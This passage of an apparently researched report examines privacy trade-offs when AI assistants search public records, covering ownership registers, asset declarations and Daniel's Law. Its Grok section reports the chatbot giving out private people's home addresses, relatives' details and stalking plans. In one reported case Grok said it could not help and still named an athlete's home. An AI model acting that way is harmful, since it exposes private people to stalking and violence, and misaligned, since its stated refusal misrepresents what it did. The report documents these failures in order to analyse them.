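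Outsiders cannot easily test the software either, because the agency keeps its rules secret. Secrecy makes it harder for dishonest officials to write a declaration that will pass. But Transparency International Ukraine's *Public urges NACP not to conceal rules of automated verification of declarations* points out that outside experts found faults in the rules when the agency published them in earlier years. Letting independent experts inspect the rules in confidence would allow some outside testing without showing officials how to evade the checks.

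### Expense claims and share trades

Some automated checks raise fewer privacy problems because they cover a narrower kind of record. In Brazil, volunteers began Serenata de Amor in 2016 to examine federal deputies' expense claims. Their program, Rosie, looked for unusual claims, such as very expensive meals, and posted them on Twitter so the public could help check them. Expense claims suit this approach well because they concern a politician's own use of public money and seldom mention relatives. An unusual claim can still be honest, so announcing it before anyone has checked it may embarrass a deputy who did nothing wrong.

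In the United States, a 2012 law requires members of Congress to report share trades worth more than $1,000 within 45 days, and several websites turn the reports into searchable lists. A program can reliably spot a late report by comparing the trade date with the filing date. Showing that a member traded on inside information is much harder, because a well-timed purchase may be luck.

The American reports also cover trades by spouses and dependent children. The husband of Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, made some of the best-known trades on these websites, which list them under her name. Voters have good reason to know about such trades, since a couple usually shares the profits. An assistant describing one should say who made it, because "the senator bought shares" and "the senator's husband bought shares" are different claims about the senator.

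### Assets in a relative's name

A simple rule that let an assistant examine officials but not their relatives would have protected OT's partner, but corrupt officials could avoid scrutiny by putting their money in relatives' names. NACP (2024) reports that a former deputy minister declared more than 10 million hryvnias in cash as his wife's property from before their marriage, and produced no documents to show where it came from. Under the simple rule, an assistant would have to ignore this cash because it was in the wife's name.

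The rule would also be unfair to honest officials. The official with the €200,000 flat may be married to a surgeon who had saved the missing €140,000. If the assistant ignores the spouse's income, it will wrongly report the official's wealth as unexplained.

Treating relatives as officials would be no better. A mayor's husband did not run for office, and his health or an earlier marriage is not evidence of the mayor's conduct. Developers' rules often distinguish public figures from private people, but a politician's spouse does not fit neatly into either group.

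A better rule would let the assistant look at a relative's assets only as far as they bear on the official's money or decisions. Suppose a resident asks whether the mayor's family has a stake in the company that won a road contract. The assistant could check the mayor's declaration and the company's filings, and answer that the mayor's husband owns 30 per cent of it. The resident can see the conflict without knowing his name, though a reporter who wants to put the allegation to him would need it and can get it from the filings. If the resident then asks for everything public about the husband, they are now asking for a profile of a private person.

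Former spouses are harder to handle, because a divorce removes their assets from the declaration and an assistant cannot tell a sham divorce from a real one. A divorce alone is not evidence of wrongdoing. *Censor.net*'s report *NACP is to re-examine Halushchenko’s declaration* describes more useful signs, such as property that an official uses but someone else owns on paper, and spending far above the family's declared income. Both concern the official's own behaviour, so an assistant that looks for them can investigate a suspicious villa without researching the former wife's life since the divorce.

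Children need the most protection, even when money spent on them is part of the evidence. A reporter asking who paid for the schooling of a minister's child needs to know the fees, the family's income and whether the minister declared a gift. An assistant can provide all of that without naming the child or identifying the school.

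## Registers of company owners in the European Union, Britain and the United States

A resident can find out whether a mayor's husband owns part of a road contractor only if a register names the contractor's owners. Over the past decade, European states built registers of company owners and opened them to everyone, but a 2022 judgment led many of them to end public access. Britain kept its register open, while the United States has stopped asking most companies who owns them.

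### What company filings reveal

A company is legally separate from the people behind it, so its creditors can usually claim only what the company owns. In return, governments require companies to file an address, the names of their directors and, in many countries, yearly accounts. A supplier asked to sell on credit can then check that the customer exists, who may sign on its behalf and whether it is likely to pay.

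The people named in these filings may be fronts for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026), a campaigners' brief, gives the usual test as a holding of at least 25 per cent. Suppose a woman owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns half of a building firm. Multiplying the two shares gives her 30 per cent of the building firm, so she is a beneficial owner even though the firm's list of shareholders names the holding company instead of her.

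The test can miss all of a company's owners, such as five siblings who each hold 20 per cent and so fall below the threshold. The EU's 2015 rules required a company that could identify no owner to name its senior managers instead, so a person listed in a register of owners may own no part of the company.

Money launderers use companies because a bank or an estate agent sees the company's name instead of theirs. If a drug dealer's company buys a flat and sells it to another of the dealer's companies, the proceeds look like ordinary business income. Transparency International EU cites a World Bank finding that 70 per cent of grand corruption cases involved anonymously owned companies. The figure shows that corrupt people often hide behind companies, but not how many companies with hidden owners are corrupt, or whether opening a register to everyone catches more crime than opening it only to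 the police.

### The owners who objected

The EU first required registers of beneficial owners in a 2015 directive. Authorities and banks could search them, but anyone else had to show a "legitimate interest", which the directive did not define. In 2018 the EU dropped that condition and let anyone see an owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence, and the nature and size of the holding. According to the preamble to the 2018 directive, quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022), public access would help the press and civil society scrutinise companies and would let people know whom they were dealing with.

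Luxembourg's law allowed the registrar to hide an entry in exceptional cases, for example if publication exposed the owner to a disproportionate risk of kidnapping, blackmail or fraud. *CJEU* (Zigo, 2023), a commentary on the case, describes two requests that the registrar refused. A real estate company wanted to hide the details of its owner, known as WM, who often travelled for work to unstable countries with high crime. A second company, Sovim, argued that showing its owner's identity to the general public violated the owner's rights to private life and data protection, without relying on any particular danger.

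Both went to court in Luxembourg, which referred questions to the Court of Justice. The court's advocate general, who gives the judges a non-binding opinion, considered the intrusion moderate because the data were limited and not especially sensitive. He would have kept public access but stopped states from publishing more than the basic details. He also wanted people to register before searching, so that owners could find out who had looked them up if necessary.

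The judges went further in November 2022 and struck down the general public's access. They called the intrusion serious because the entries allowed anyone, including people whose curiosity had nothing to do with money laundering, to profile a person's wealth and investments. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022), adds that once the data are public, people can keep them and pass them on, which makes abuse harder to fight.

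The court accepted that preventing money laundering could justify even a serious intrusion, and that publicity helped to prevent it. But it did not think access for everyone was strictly necessary. The European Commission had said that "legitimate interest" was hard to define, and the judges replied that this did not justify giving everyone access. A few months earlier, in the Lithuanian case, they had rejected a similar argument from the ethics commission, which said it lacked staff. They also held that fighting money laundering is mainly a job for authorities and banks, and that the EU's principle of transparency applies to public bodies more than to private companies.

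The judges compared general access with the older system and found that any added benefit was too small to offset the added intrusion. This is the weakest step in their reasoning. Open Ownership, which promotes ownership registers, reports in *Striking a balance* that the older systems were ineffective, and that investigative journalists and civil society groups often could not get access or could not use the data properly. The court could answer that the EU should have fixed the old system before abandoning it, as the EU later tried to do.

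Because the court had struck down the general rule, it never decided how much danger an owner must face to qualify for an exemption, or whether WM's fears of kidnapping were enough.

### The registers close

The judges had said that journalists and civil society organisations working against money laundering have a legitimate interest, but many registers still denied them access. *Transparency but not at any cost*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, listed Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Luxembourg and the Netherlands among the first to restrict access, and Transparency International EU counts at least eight countries that suspended it, including for the press. Fourteen states formally kept their registers public, though some charged fees or made users download entries one at a time. A year later, Transparency International's *EU court ruling on beneficial ownership registers* found that in 13 of the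 27 member states, journalists and campaigners either had no access or often had to meet complex requirements to get it.

Open registers had produced results before then. In 2018 the Czech branch of Transparency International used a Slovak register to show that Andrej Babiš, then the Czech prime minister, was still the beneficial owner of a large agricultural group. It mattered that the register was foreign, because a politician has less influence over a registrar abroad than over one at home.

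OpenLux, an investigation of Luxembourg's register by a group of news organisations, linked companies there to people suspected of corruption, embezzlement, organised crime and tax crime. It also found that in 2020, the year after the register opened, Luxembourg deregistered more companies than it registered for the first time in its history. Transparency International EU presents this as a sign of how secretive Luxembourg's financial centre had been. Some owners may well have left to avoid exposure, but 2020 was also the first year of the pandemic, and others may have closed dormant companies to avoid the new paperwork.

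Investigators' evidence of what they lost consists mostly of refused requests. Nobody can count the stories that reporters did not write because they could not see who owned a company. Leaks can fill some of the gap, but as Zigo points out, they are sporadic, and reporters cannot get one on request about a particular firm.

### Kidnapping and fraud

Transparency International EU thinks the kidnapping argument is overstated. It argues in a brief that a register shows neither an owner's net worth nor a company's assets, that many rich people publicise their own wealth, and that owners can usually give a work address. It also claims there is no evidence that disclosure leads to privacy problems.

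The reply is more convincing for a single entry than for a search that combines several. If a register shows that a man owns half of a company, and the company's accounts show net assets of €8 million, his share is worth roughly €4 million. Land records or an old filing may give his address. An AI assistant could do all of this in response to one question.

Home addresses are the most dangerous detail. After kidnappers attacked cryptocurrency entrepreneurs in France in 2025, the French government let company directors hide their home addresses in the commercial register. The EU's basic list of owners' details never included an address, but some member states added one, and the advocate general singled out home addresses as a serious intrusion. The owners' fear is therefore a good reason to remove addresses and exempt people in danger, but a weaker reason to hide the name of everyone who owns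 a quarter of a company.

Privacy advocates also doubt that access restrictions keep the wrong people out. *Access to BO-Registers under new EU rules* (2024), a letter to EU officials from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, cites Pablo González, a Spanish journalist whom Poland arrested on suspicion of spying and who went to Russia in a prisoner swap. A press card would presumably have given him access to an ownership register. The letter overstates journalists' access under the new rules by calling it "immediate, unfiltered, direct and free", because registers may check journalists first and charge them a fee.

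### Access for those with a legitimate interest

The EU wrote new rules in 2024 as part of a wider package against money laundering, and this time it defined who has a legitimate interest. The European Union's *Specific access rules to beneficial ownership registers for persons with legitimate interest* (2024) presume that journalists, campaigners and academics have such an interest if their work is connected with fighting money laundering or related crimes. The rules presume the same for public bodies that award contracts, and for people likely to do business with a company who want to be sure the deal has no link to money laundering. Anyone else can apply, and the body that runs the register decides each case individually.

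Successful applicants see the same basic details that the public saw before 2022. Journalists, campaigners and academics also see past owners, a description of the chain of control, and companies that dissolved in the previous five years. The extra information matters because a suspect may have sold a company, at least on paper, before anyone began to investigate.

Applicants prove their interest with documents about their occupation. Most must also show a connection with the particular company they want to look up, but journalists, campaigners and academics need not, so they can search one company after another without justifying each search. Since 10 November 2026, the European Union's *Procedure for the verification and mutual recognition of a legitimate interest* (2024) has required the register to answer within 12 working days, with extensions when many requests arrive at once. Approval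 lasts three years, and other member states must accept it as proof of the person's occupation. The register can refuse or withdraw access if it has a reasonable concern that someone will use the data for an unrelated purpose, but it must give reasons, and the applicant can appeal.

Registers must not alert a company when someone looks it up, but they keep a log, and an owner can ask who has consulted their entry. If it was a journalist or campaigner, the owner learns only that person's occupation. Even that may prompt a guilty owner to move money, especially in a small country where few reporters cover financial crime.

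### Progress by late 2026

Early tests of access went badly for campaigners. In 2025 Transparency International asked for access to registers in 14 EU countries, and Transparency International Ireland's *TI tested access to beneficial ownership registers in 14 EU countries* (2025) reports that Ireland refused. Member states had to put the detailed rules on access into national law by 10 July 2026. In September the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 of the EU's 27 states for not declaring that they had done so.

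Abbott Pugh (2026), in *Two months on*, checked what those 18 had done by 25 November, the deadline for replies. Only Austria had new rules in force. Greece had passed a law but was not yet taking applications. Germany, Poland and the Netherlands had bills in parliament, Bulgaria had finished a consultation and Estonia had announced a change of plan. Abbott Pugh found no new steps in the other eleven. A notice does not always mean a closed register, since France and Luxembourg already give access to some people with a legitimate interest.

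Estonia's register is still more open than EU law requires because the country missed the EU's deadline. *Estonia Misses EU Deadline on Company Ownership* (Teige, 2026) reports that anyone can still search it by a person's name, which can reveal that two apparently unrelated businesses share an owner. The Czech Republic, by contrast, sharply restricted access in December 2025. Novinky's *Do evidence skutečných majitelů firem bude možné nahlížet jen v případě oprávněného* (2026) reports that the government then sent parliament a bill to put the restriction into law.

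The new rules leave out people with ordinary reasons to search the registers. A tenant whose landlord is a company may want to know who owns it before paying a deposit. Although the tenant is about to do business with the company, a registrar could refuse the request because the tenant is worried about the deposit, not money laundering.

### Britain's open register

The same tenant could get an answer in Britain in a minute, because the registrar, Companies House, lets anyone search its register for free. The register lists directors and "people with significant control", the British term for beneficial owners. The Companies House guide *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) explains that such a person may hold more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes, appoint or remove directors, or influence key decisions without formally owning anything.

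The public can see an owner's month and year of birth but not the day, and a contact address instead of a home address. Many people who run a small business from home give their home as the contact address, so their home address is public anyway. Owners at serious risk of violence or intimidation can apply to have their details hidden.

For years the British register was open but unreliable, because Companies House did not check who people were. Criminals could register companies under invented or stolen names, so a search could show that someone ran a company they had never heard of. Since 18 November 2025, directors and owners have had to verify their identity, with the duty phased in over a year. Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, reports that 88.1 per cent of companies had met the requirements tied to their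 yearly statement by 11 November 2026. The 12 million in the title counts appointments, and one person can hold several, so fewer people than that have been verified. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced the first prosecutions in September.

Verification can confirm that a name belongs to a real person, but not that this person controls the company, because someone paid to act as a front can pass the check with a genuine passport.

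Trusts leave another gap. The UK Government (2026) explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee that when a trust holds the shares, the company must report the trustee and any beneficiary who has, or has the right to, significant influence or control over the trust's activities. Most British trusts must record their beneficiaries in a separate register, which, unlike the open company register, people can consult only on application. Guernsey, a self-governing island under the British Crown, has also chosen an application system for its ownership register, which journalists and campaigners will be able to use, according to Guernsey Press' *P&R agrees move for more transparency about owners* (2026).

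### The American retreat

The United States never opened its ownership data to the public. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required most small companies to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the Treasury. Law enforcement could use the data, and so could banks if the customer agreed. Companies began to report in 2024.

In March 2025 the Treasury issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, and they could leave out American owners. The Treasury wanted to spare small businesses the paperwork, which burdened millions of honest firms. But the exemption depends on where a company was formed, not on who owns it, so a foreign criminal can avoid reporting by setting up an American company.

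| | EU (2024 rules) | Britain | United States (March 2025 rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports owners | Most companies | Most companies | Foreign companies registered to do business there |
| Who may look | Authorities, banks, people with a legitimate interest | Anyone | Authorities, and banks with the customer's consent |
| Owner's birth date shown to those users | Full date for authorities, month and year for people with a legitimate interest | Month and year | Full date |

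The American change goes further than the Luxembourg judgment in that American authorities no longer collect most of the information, whereas European police can still look up owners that the public cannot see.

State registers do not make up for this. Delaware, where many American companies are formed, does not ask a new limited liability company for its owners' names. The public filing names a registered agent, a person or firm that accepts legal papers for the company, and one agent may serve thousands of companies. An assistant that reported the agent as the owner would confuse roles, as Copilot did when it mistook a court reporter for a criminal. It should say that the filing does not identify the owner.

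### An assistant working for a journalist

Suppose an approved reporter in Austria wants to know whether the five companies bidding for a hospital contract are really competitors. An assistant could look up their owners and find that one man owns three of the companies. The reporter could do this by hand, but an assistant could repeat it for every contract the hospital has awarded in ten years. Open Ownership's *European Union takes important steps towards standardised and interoperable beneficial ownership information* suggests that journalists and campaigners may get the full dataset as well as single entries, though it says this is unclear.

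The access rules do not mention assistants that act for an approved person. Registers must verify that person's identity at each visit, and the approval is for a particular purpose. It would be safest for the reporter to log in and for the assistant to work only inside that session, without keeping the results for other users or for training. Otherwise the assistant's developer would gradually acquire a copy of a register it has no right to search. The Courtsdesk dispute shows why the reporter should agree on this arrangement with the registrar before the first search.

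If the reporter used the same login to find out what else their own landlord owns, the approval would not cover that purpose. An assistant with information about how it got access can point this out.

### A bank's automated check

Banks must identify the owners of companies that become their customers, and the EU gives them access to the registers for this purpose. Software already does much of this work by comparing the owners a customer declares with those in the register, then searching for the same people on sanctions lists. The EU also gives access to the firms that make such software. In the preamble to the 2024 directive, the Council of the European Union explains that these products help banks judge how risky a customer is. It adds that suppliers may offer the register data only to authorities and to businesses with anti-money-laundering duties. A supplier therefore could not lawfully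 sell the same search to an employer or a landlord.

The main danger for the customer is a false match. In the earlier example of a landlord who shared a name with 49 other people, a matching birth year left only a 55 per cent chance that the record was the right person's. If the bank's software can also match the birth month, as the British register allows, each namesake has a 1 in 720 chance of matching, and the chance that the record is the right person's rises to about 94 per cent. Matching the full date would raise it above 99 per cent.

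Hiding the day of birth therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, which supports the compromise of showing just the month and year, as Britain does for the public and the EU does for people with a legitimate interest. But a bank that turned away everyone who matched on month and year would be wrong about one time in sixteen, so it should ask the customer for the full date before it decides. A German court has held a business portal responsible for software that attached a notice to the wrong company, so a bank could not count on avoiding responsibility by blaming its supplier.

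### Copies that outlive the closure

Copies made while a register was open remain after it closes. For the OpenLux investigation, journalists copied Luxembourg's register and made it searchable by owner, which the official site did not allow. Companies House offers its ownership data as a free bulk download, so if Britain closed its register, complete copies would remain around the world. Text from such copies may also be in the training data of language models, and registrars cannot remove it from there.

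Closing a register to the public favours those who had already copied it. A large newsroom or a data broker may still have a 2022 copy of Luxembourg's register, while a reporter who starts work today has to apply for access. Closure protects owners only partly, but the protection grows as they sell shares, move and start new companies, because the old copies go out of date.

A copy of an ownership register becomes less reliable as it ages. If a woman sold her company in 2023, a copy from 2022 still shows her as its owner, and an assistant relying on it might connect her with a fraud the buyer committed later. The assistant should give the date of the copy, and check the current register if the user is entitled to search it.

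Whether the assistant may use the copy depends partly on where its developer operates. In the United States, the rule from *Cox* strongly protects people who repeat facts they obtained lawfully. Under the GDPR, anyone who keeps such a copy needs their own legal ground, and the register's earlier openness is not enough by itself. A newspaper's archive has a much better claim than a website selling reports on rich people. If a developer let its assistant search an old copy for any user, the owners still in it would again be exposed to the general access that the court struck down. The developer could reasonably let the assistant confirm who owned a named company on a stated date, but have it decline to list a private person's holdings from a register that is now closed.

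## Home addresses given out by Grok in 2025

A register of company owners can leave out home addresses, but property deeds, voter rolls and court filings often contain them. American data brokers copy these records and sell access to them, searchable by name. In December 2025 the technology site Futurism reported that Grok, xAI's chatbot, gave out private people's home addresses for free when given little more than a name.

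### The Futurism test

Grok had published a celebrity's address a few days earlier. Dave Portnoy, who founded the sports media company Barstool Sports, had posted a photograph of his vandalised front lawn on X, the social network where Grok replies to users in public. Another user liked the mailbox and asked Grok where the house was. Wilkins, in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy's Home Address*, reports that Grok answered with a street address, which seemed to match the photograph, and that X counted more than 1.3 million views of the reply. (To dox someone is to publish their private details online.)

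Futurism then tried the free web version of Grok on 33 people who were not public figures. The prompts could be as simple as a name followed by the word "address". Dupré, in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, gives these counts:

| What Grok returned | Number of names |
|---|---|
| A correct, current home address | 10 |
| A former home address | 7 |
| A correct work address | 4 |
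| Details of other people instead | 12 |
| A flat refusal | 1 |

The rows add up to 34, so either one name belongs in two rows or Dupré's "dozen" for the fourth row is approximate. In many of those dozen cases, Grok gave a user looking for one person a list of people with similar names and their supposed addresses, then offered to narrow the search.

Although the reporters had asked for only one fact, Grok also gave phone numbers, email addresses, and the names and addresses of relatives. One answer named several of a person's children.

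ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests and cited privacy. xAI did not respond to Futurism's questions. Its terms of service prohibit using Grok to violate someone's privacy, but Dupré found that Grok's model card, a document describing the model and its safeguards, did not list requests for personal information among the harmful requests that Grok should reject.

Dupré's second article, *Elon Musk's Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking*, describes requests that gave Grok more reason for suspicion. The reporters asked how a stalker would behave and how to get close to particular people, and Grok drew up detailed plans. When they asked about meeting an athlete at his house, Grok said it could not help but still told them where he lived. The three rival chatbots and Meta AI resisted the same prompts.

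The first test is too small to show how often Grok gave out correct addresses. Even if the 33 names had been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 17 to 47 per cent. The sample was probably not random, because the reporters needed to know where people lived in order to check the answers. The reporters also tested only one version of Grok at one time, and gave no counts for the other chatbots. But whatever the exact rate, a safeguard that failed for at least ten private people was clearly inadequate.

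### A refusal and a second question

In January 2026 Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI whether they could provide "someone's home address", and all four refused. He had not named anyone, so his test shows how the chatbots described their limits but not whether they would have kept to them when given a real name.

Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he might look. Both gave general directions and warned him not to harass anyone. Gemini named specific commercial services. ChatGPT at first described only broad categories and suggested asking the person directly, then named services when Sherman asked for them. He preferred ChatGPT's first answer because it left the user one more step to take.

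One extra question is a very small obstacle, and a warning about harassment will not deter a harasser. But a chatbot that refused to explain which public records contain addresses would also turn away people who want to know where their own address appears. An assistant could explain what a record is for and how to have an address removed from it, without helping a user find out where a particular person lives.

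### From a public record to a chatbot

Addresses enter public records for limited reasons. A deed identifies a property and its owner, a voter roll helps officials and parties check that people vote in the right district, and a court filing shows where to send legal papers. In a paper archive, practical obscurity (the difficulty of finding a record) protects the address, and the office may also restrict who can see the record or how they can use it.

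A data broker removes both protections. It copies records from many offices, links the entries that seem to belong to one person, and sells the result to people who may be hundreds of miles away. Sherman writes that buyers rarely face a serious background check. Newstalk ZB's *Minnesota shooting targeting political figures renews calls for online privacy laws* points out that people often don't know they are listed. They therefore have no reason to ask the broker to remove them.

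Sherman notes that at least some of the home addresses in Futurism's screenshots were credited to a data broker. Chatbot users don't need to know that brokers exist, and they avoid the effort of using a broker's site. Dupré describes such databases as crowded and hard to read, and says Grok was efficient at comparing them with social media profiles, workplace websites and school records.

A chatbot can also take an address straight from a public document. Novak (2026), a reporter, asked several chatbots for his own contact details. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, he reports that ChatGPT gave him an old address and phone number, apparently from an online copy of an open-records request he sent to a federal agency in 2016. Readers could have learned just as much about the agency from a copy without his address.

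Sherman also blames AI companies for lobbying to keep the right to scrape public records (copy them automatically in bulk). He argues that this lobbying helps data brokers, who depend on the same right, and he doubts that AI companies will change their position, because scraping is central to their business. His argument supports limits on collecting home addresses better than limits on scraping in general, since a ban on copying court records in bulk would also have stopped Courtsdesk's archive for journalists.

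### Stalking and the Minnesota attacks

According to figures Dupré quotes from a prevention centre, roughly one in three American women and one in six American men will be stalked in their lifetime. At those rates, a chatbot with millions of users will receive requests from some people who are stalking the person they ask about. The figures do not show how many stalkers got an address from a data broker or a chatbot.

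In June 2025 Vance Boelter killed Melissa Hortman, a Minnesota state legislator, and her husband Mark at their home. He also shot another legislator, John Hoffman, and Hoffman's wife, both of whom survived. Newstalk ZB reports that police searching his car found a handwritten list of more than 45 officials, with Hortman's home address beside her name, and the names of 11 people-search websites. Boelter pleaded guilty, and in July 2026 a judge sentenced him to two life terms plus 40 years, according to WTOP News' *Man who killed Minnesota lawmaker Melissa Hortman sentenced to life* (2026).

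Sources disagree about how much Boelter's notebooks prove. EPIC's *Data Broker Threats Public Officials* (2025) states that court documents show he used brokers' websites to find the legislators' homes, and an expert told The Record that the evidence was "overwhelming". But 404 Media's *The People Search Sites in the Suspected Minnesota Killer's Notebook* points out that a list of sites does not prove he got the addresses from them, and that Hortman's address was on her campaign website. The Minnesota Star Tribune also said it was unclear whether he got the addresses from those sites. Boelter had also written that most American property records are public, according to Gizmodo's *Alleged Minnesota Shooter Used Data Brokers to Find Lawmakers' Addresses*.

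Boelter's notebooks show that he researched data brokers while planning the attacks, but closing every broker might not have stopped him from finding Hortman. The evidence concerned websites, not chatbots. The case shows what a violent person can do with a home address, but any added danger from AI is inferred from how much easier it makes finding one.

EPIC also lists the 2022 attack on Nancy Pelosi's husband and the 2023 murder of a Maryland judge. Both happened at the victims' homes, but that does not show where the attackers got the addresses.

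### Daniel's Law and the data brokers

After the murder of Rebecca Schaeffer, Congress restricted the release of drivers' records. It has done much less about people-search sites. A federal act protects judges' personal information, and many states let victims of domestic violence use a substitute address in public records, but neither protects most people.

New Jersey's Daniel's Law lets judges, prosecutors, police officers and their immediate families tell a business to stop disclosing their home addresses or unpublished phone numbers. The business has ten working days to comply and can owe at least $1,000 for each violation if it does not (Wildstein 2026, *N.J. Supreme Court says Daniel's Law imposes liability without proof of fault*).

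Most of the litigation comes from Atlas Data Privacy Corporation, which runs an online service for sending these notices. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm that represents companies Atlas has targeted, says Atlas has filed hundreds of lawsuits and made demands that businesses could not meet, such as one to remove hundreds of records by Christmas Eve. Privacy Daily's *NJ Supreme Court Strikes Down First Amendment Challenge to Daniel's Law* (2025) reports that some privacy lawyers call the suits "frivolous". These critics have an interest in the outcome, but a short deadline and a fixed minimum payment do give Atlas a reason to send notices in large batches.

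The companies argue that the law violates their freedom of speech. A federal trial court had let the cases continue because it read the law as punishing only businesses that were at least negligent. In August 2026 New Jersey's highest court unanimously rejected that reading. Legislators had removed wording about a "reasonable person" in 2022 and required proof of wilful or reckless conduct only for punitive damages. A business can therefore owe ordinary damages even if it tried to comply and made an honest mistake.

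That ruling left the constitutional question to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey. Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal* reports that the companies must keep exchanging evidence with Atlas while they wait. The West Virginia law that another appeals court struck down in October 2026 is only partly comparable to New Jersey's. Smalley explains that it let officials sue a business without first alerting it, whereas New Jersey's law gives the business a warning and time to act. In April 2026 a federal court in New Jersey upheld Daniel's Law as applied to a political fundraising company, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel's Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026).

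Some of the companies also rely on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey's Daniel's Law Suit Survives Initial Preemption Test* (2025) reports that a court found it largely too early to decide whether that defence works. A chatbot developer would have a weaker claim to this protection than such a website, because its own model generates the answer.

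To recognise protected addresses, a developer that received such notices would have to keep a list of where judges and police officers live, which would be very valuable to an attacker. Blocking every request that names an officer would avoid storing addresses, but it would also block requests about everyone else with that name. A rule against giving out any private person's home address needs no list, and it also protects stalking victims, whom Daniel's Law does not cover unless they belong to one of the groups it protects.

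New Jersey has since passed a broader data broker law, which took effect in June 2026 and bans some sales of sensitive data. Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law* reports that regulators postponed broker registration until spring.

### Regulators and later tests

No regulator appears to have taken public action against xAI over the addresses. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) contacted X and xAI in January 2026, but its *Statement in response to Grok AI on X* (2026) mentions only "content produced by Grok". The statement came four days after Reuters reported that Grok was generating sexualised images of real people. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) collects official responses to those images. An OECD monitoring project lists the addresses as an AI incident, but its entry, *Grok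 AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals*, is AI-generated and does not represent the organisation's official view.

By May 2026 the chatbots' behaviour seemed to have changed. When Novak asked for his own phone number, Grok refused, even after he said it was a matter of life and death. Claude, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity also refused. ChatGPT, which had refused requests from Futurism and Sherman, gave him the old number and address. When he asked for another number, it gave him one belonging to a different Matt Novak.

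xAI may have strengthened Grok's safeguards, but Novak's test cannot confirm it. He asked about one person, mostly about a phone number, and Grok recognised that he was asking about himself. The results do show that one refusal is poor evidence of how a chatbot will treat the next request. University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026) describes continuing research on how people can use chatbots to find personal information, and larger studies of profile building are discussed below.

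### When a search engine gives the same answer

Many people would object that a chatbot's refusal to give out an address is pointless when anyone can find it another way. Dupré acknowledges that the databases Grok searched generally do not break federal privacy law. Novak recalls that every home in every American city used to get a phone book listing nearly everyone's address, and people thought this was normal. If it is legal to sell an address and easy to find it with a search engine, a chatbot's refusal may inconvenience honest users and only briefly delay dangerous ones.

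The phone book is a weaker precedent than it seems. It covered one area, so the reader had to know which area the person lived in, and people could pay to stay out of it. It did not list anyone's children, workplace or previous homes. Someone who had fled a violent partner could move to another city and stay out of the phone book there, but a nationwide search by name defeats that precaution.

Speed matters most when someone wants many addresses. Suppose finding one takes 15 minutes by hand and 15 seconds with a chatbot. Finding the addresses of 45 officials would then take more than 11 hours by hand, but about 11 minutes with the chatbot. A killer who plans for months will spend 11 hours searching, so a chatbot's refusal would probably not have stopped Boelter. A refusal is more likely to stop someone who is furious after an argument and might calm down before finishing the search by hand.

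Errors also count against the objection. In Futurism's test, Grok gave a former address or other people's details about twice as often as a correct current home address. An angry user who trusts a wrong answer may go to a stranger's home. Search results can be just as wrong, but they usually show several candidates, so the user can at least see the uncertainty.

The objection does show that chatbot refusals cannot replace limits on brokers. As long as brokers sell the addresses, a refusal protects people only from those who give up easily. That protection still has some value, because honest users lose little from a refusal if they have another way to get what they need.

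### Serving legal papers and other needs

A tenant who sues a landlord over a deposit has to deliver the court papers, which usually requires an address. The assistant can first check the lease, which may give an address for legal notices. If the landlord is a company, the papers can go to its registered agent. Otherwise the assistant can explain how to hire a process server, a person who delivers legal documents for a fee, or ask the court to allow another delivery method.

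ChatGPT's answer to Sherman also mentioned courts, process servers, lawyers and licensed investigators, and noted that the law binds these professionals. They do not always prevent harm, since a private investigator found Rebecca Schaeffer's address for her killer. A tenant who is owed a few hundred dollars may also be unable to afford one. A developer that tells its assistant to refuse addresses should therefore make sure the assistant can explain cheaper options, such as fee waivers and court forms.

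The prisoner who wanted his former girlfriend's address for a paternity suit could also have had a third party make the delivery. A process server could have brought her the papers without telling him where she lived, as long as the court kept her address out of the documents he received.

Other requests begin with a property. A homeowner whose fence has been crushed by a neighbour's tree may need to know who owns the empty house next door. The homeowner already has the address and wants the owner's name, which property registers exist to provide. An assistant can usually help with that, but it needs to be more cautious when a user gives a person's name and asks where that person lives. OpenAI's written rule on addresses, discussed below, is one developer's approach to such requests.

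## What developers' written rules tell models to do

OpenAI's written rules would have required a refusal for all 33 names that Futurism gave to Grok. A specification, a developer's written statement of how its models should behave, can determine how a model responds to a request for a home address even when the requester's identity is unknown. The same rules are much less clear about a neighbour's old conviction or shares owned by a mayor's husband.

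Developers around the world have begun to publish specifications for their models, but Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that there is little independent guidance on how to write one. The clauses discussed below come from the 27 October 2025 edition of OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI revised the document a year later, so some of the wording may have changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two editions similar in philosophy and in practice.

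### OpenAI's privacy rule

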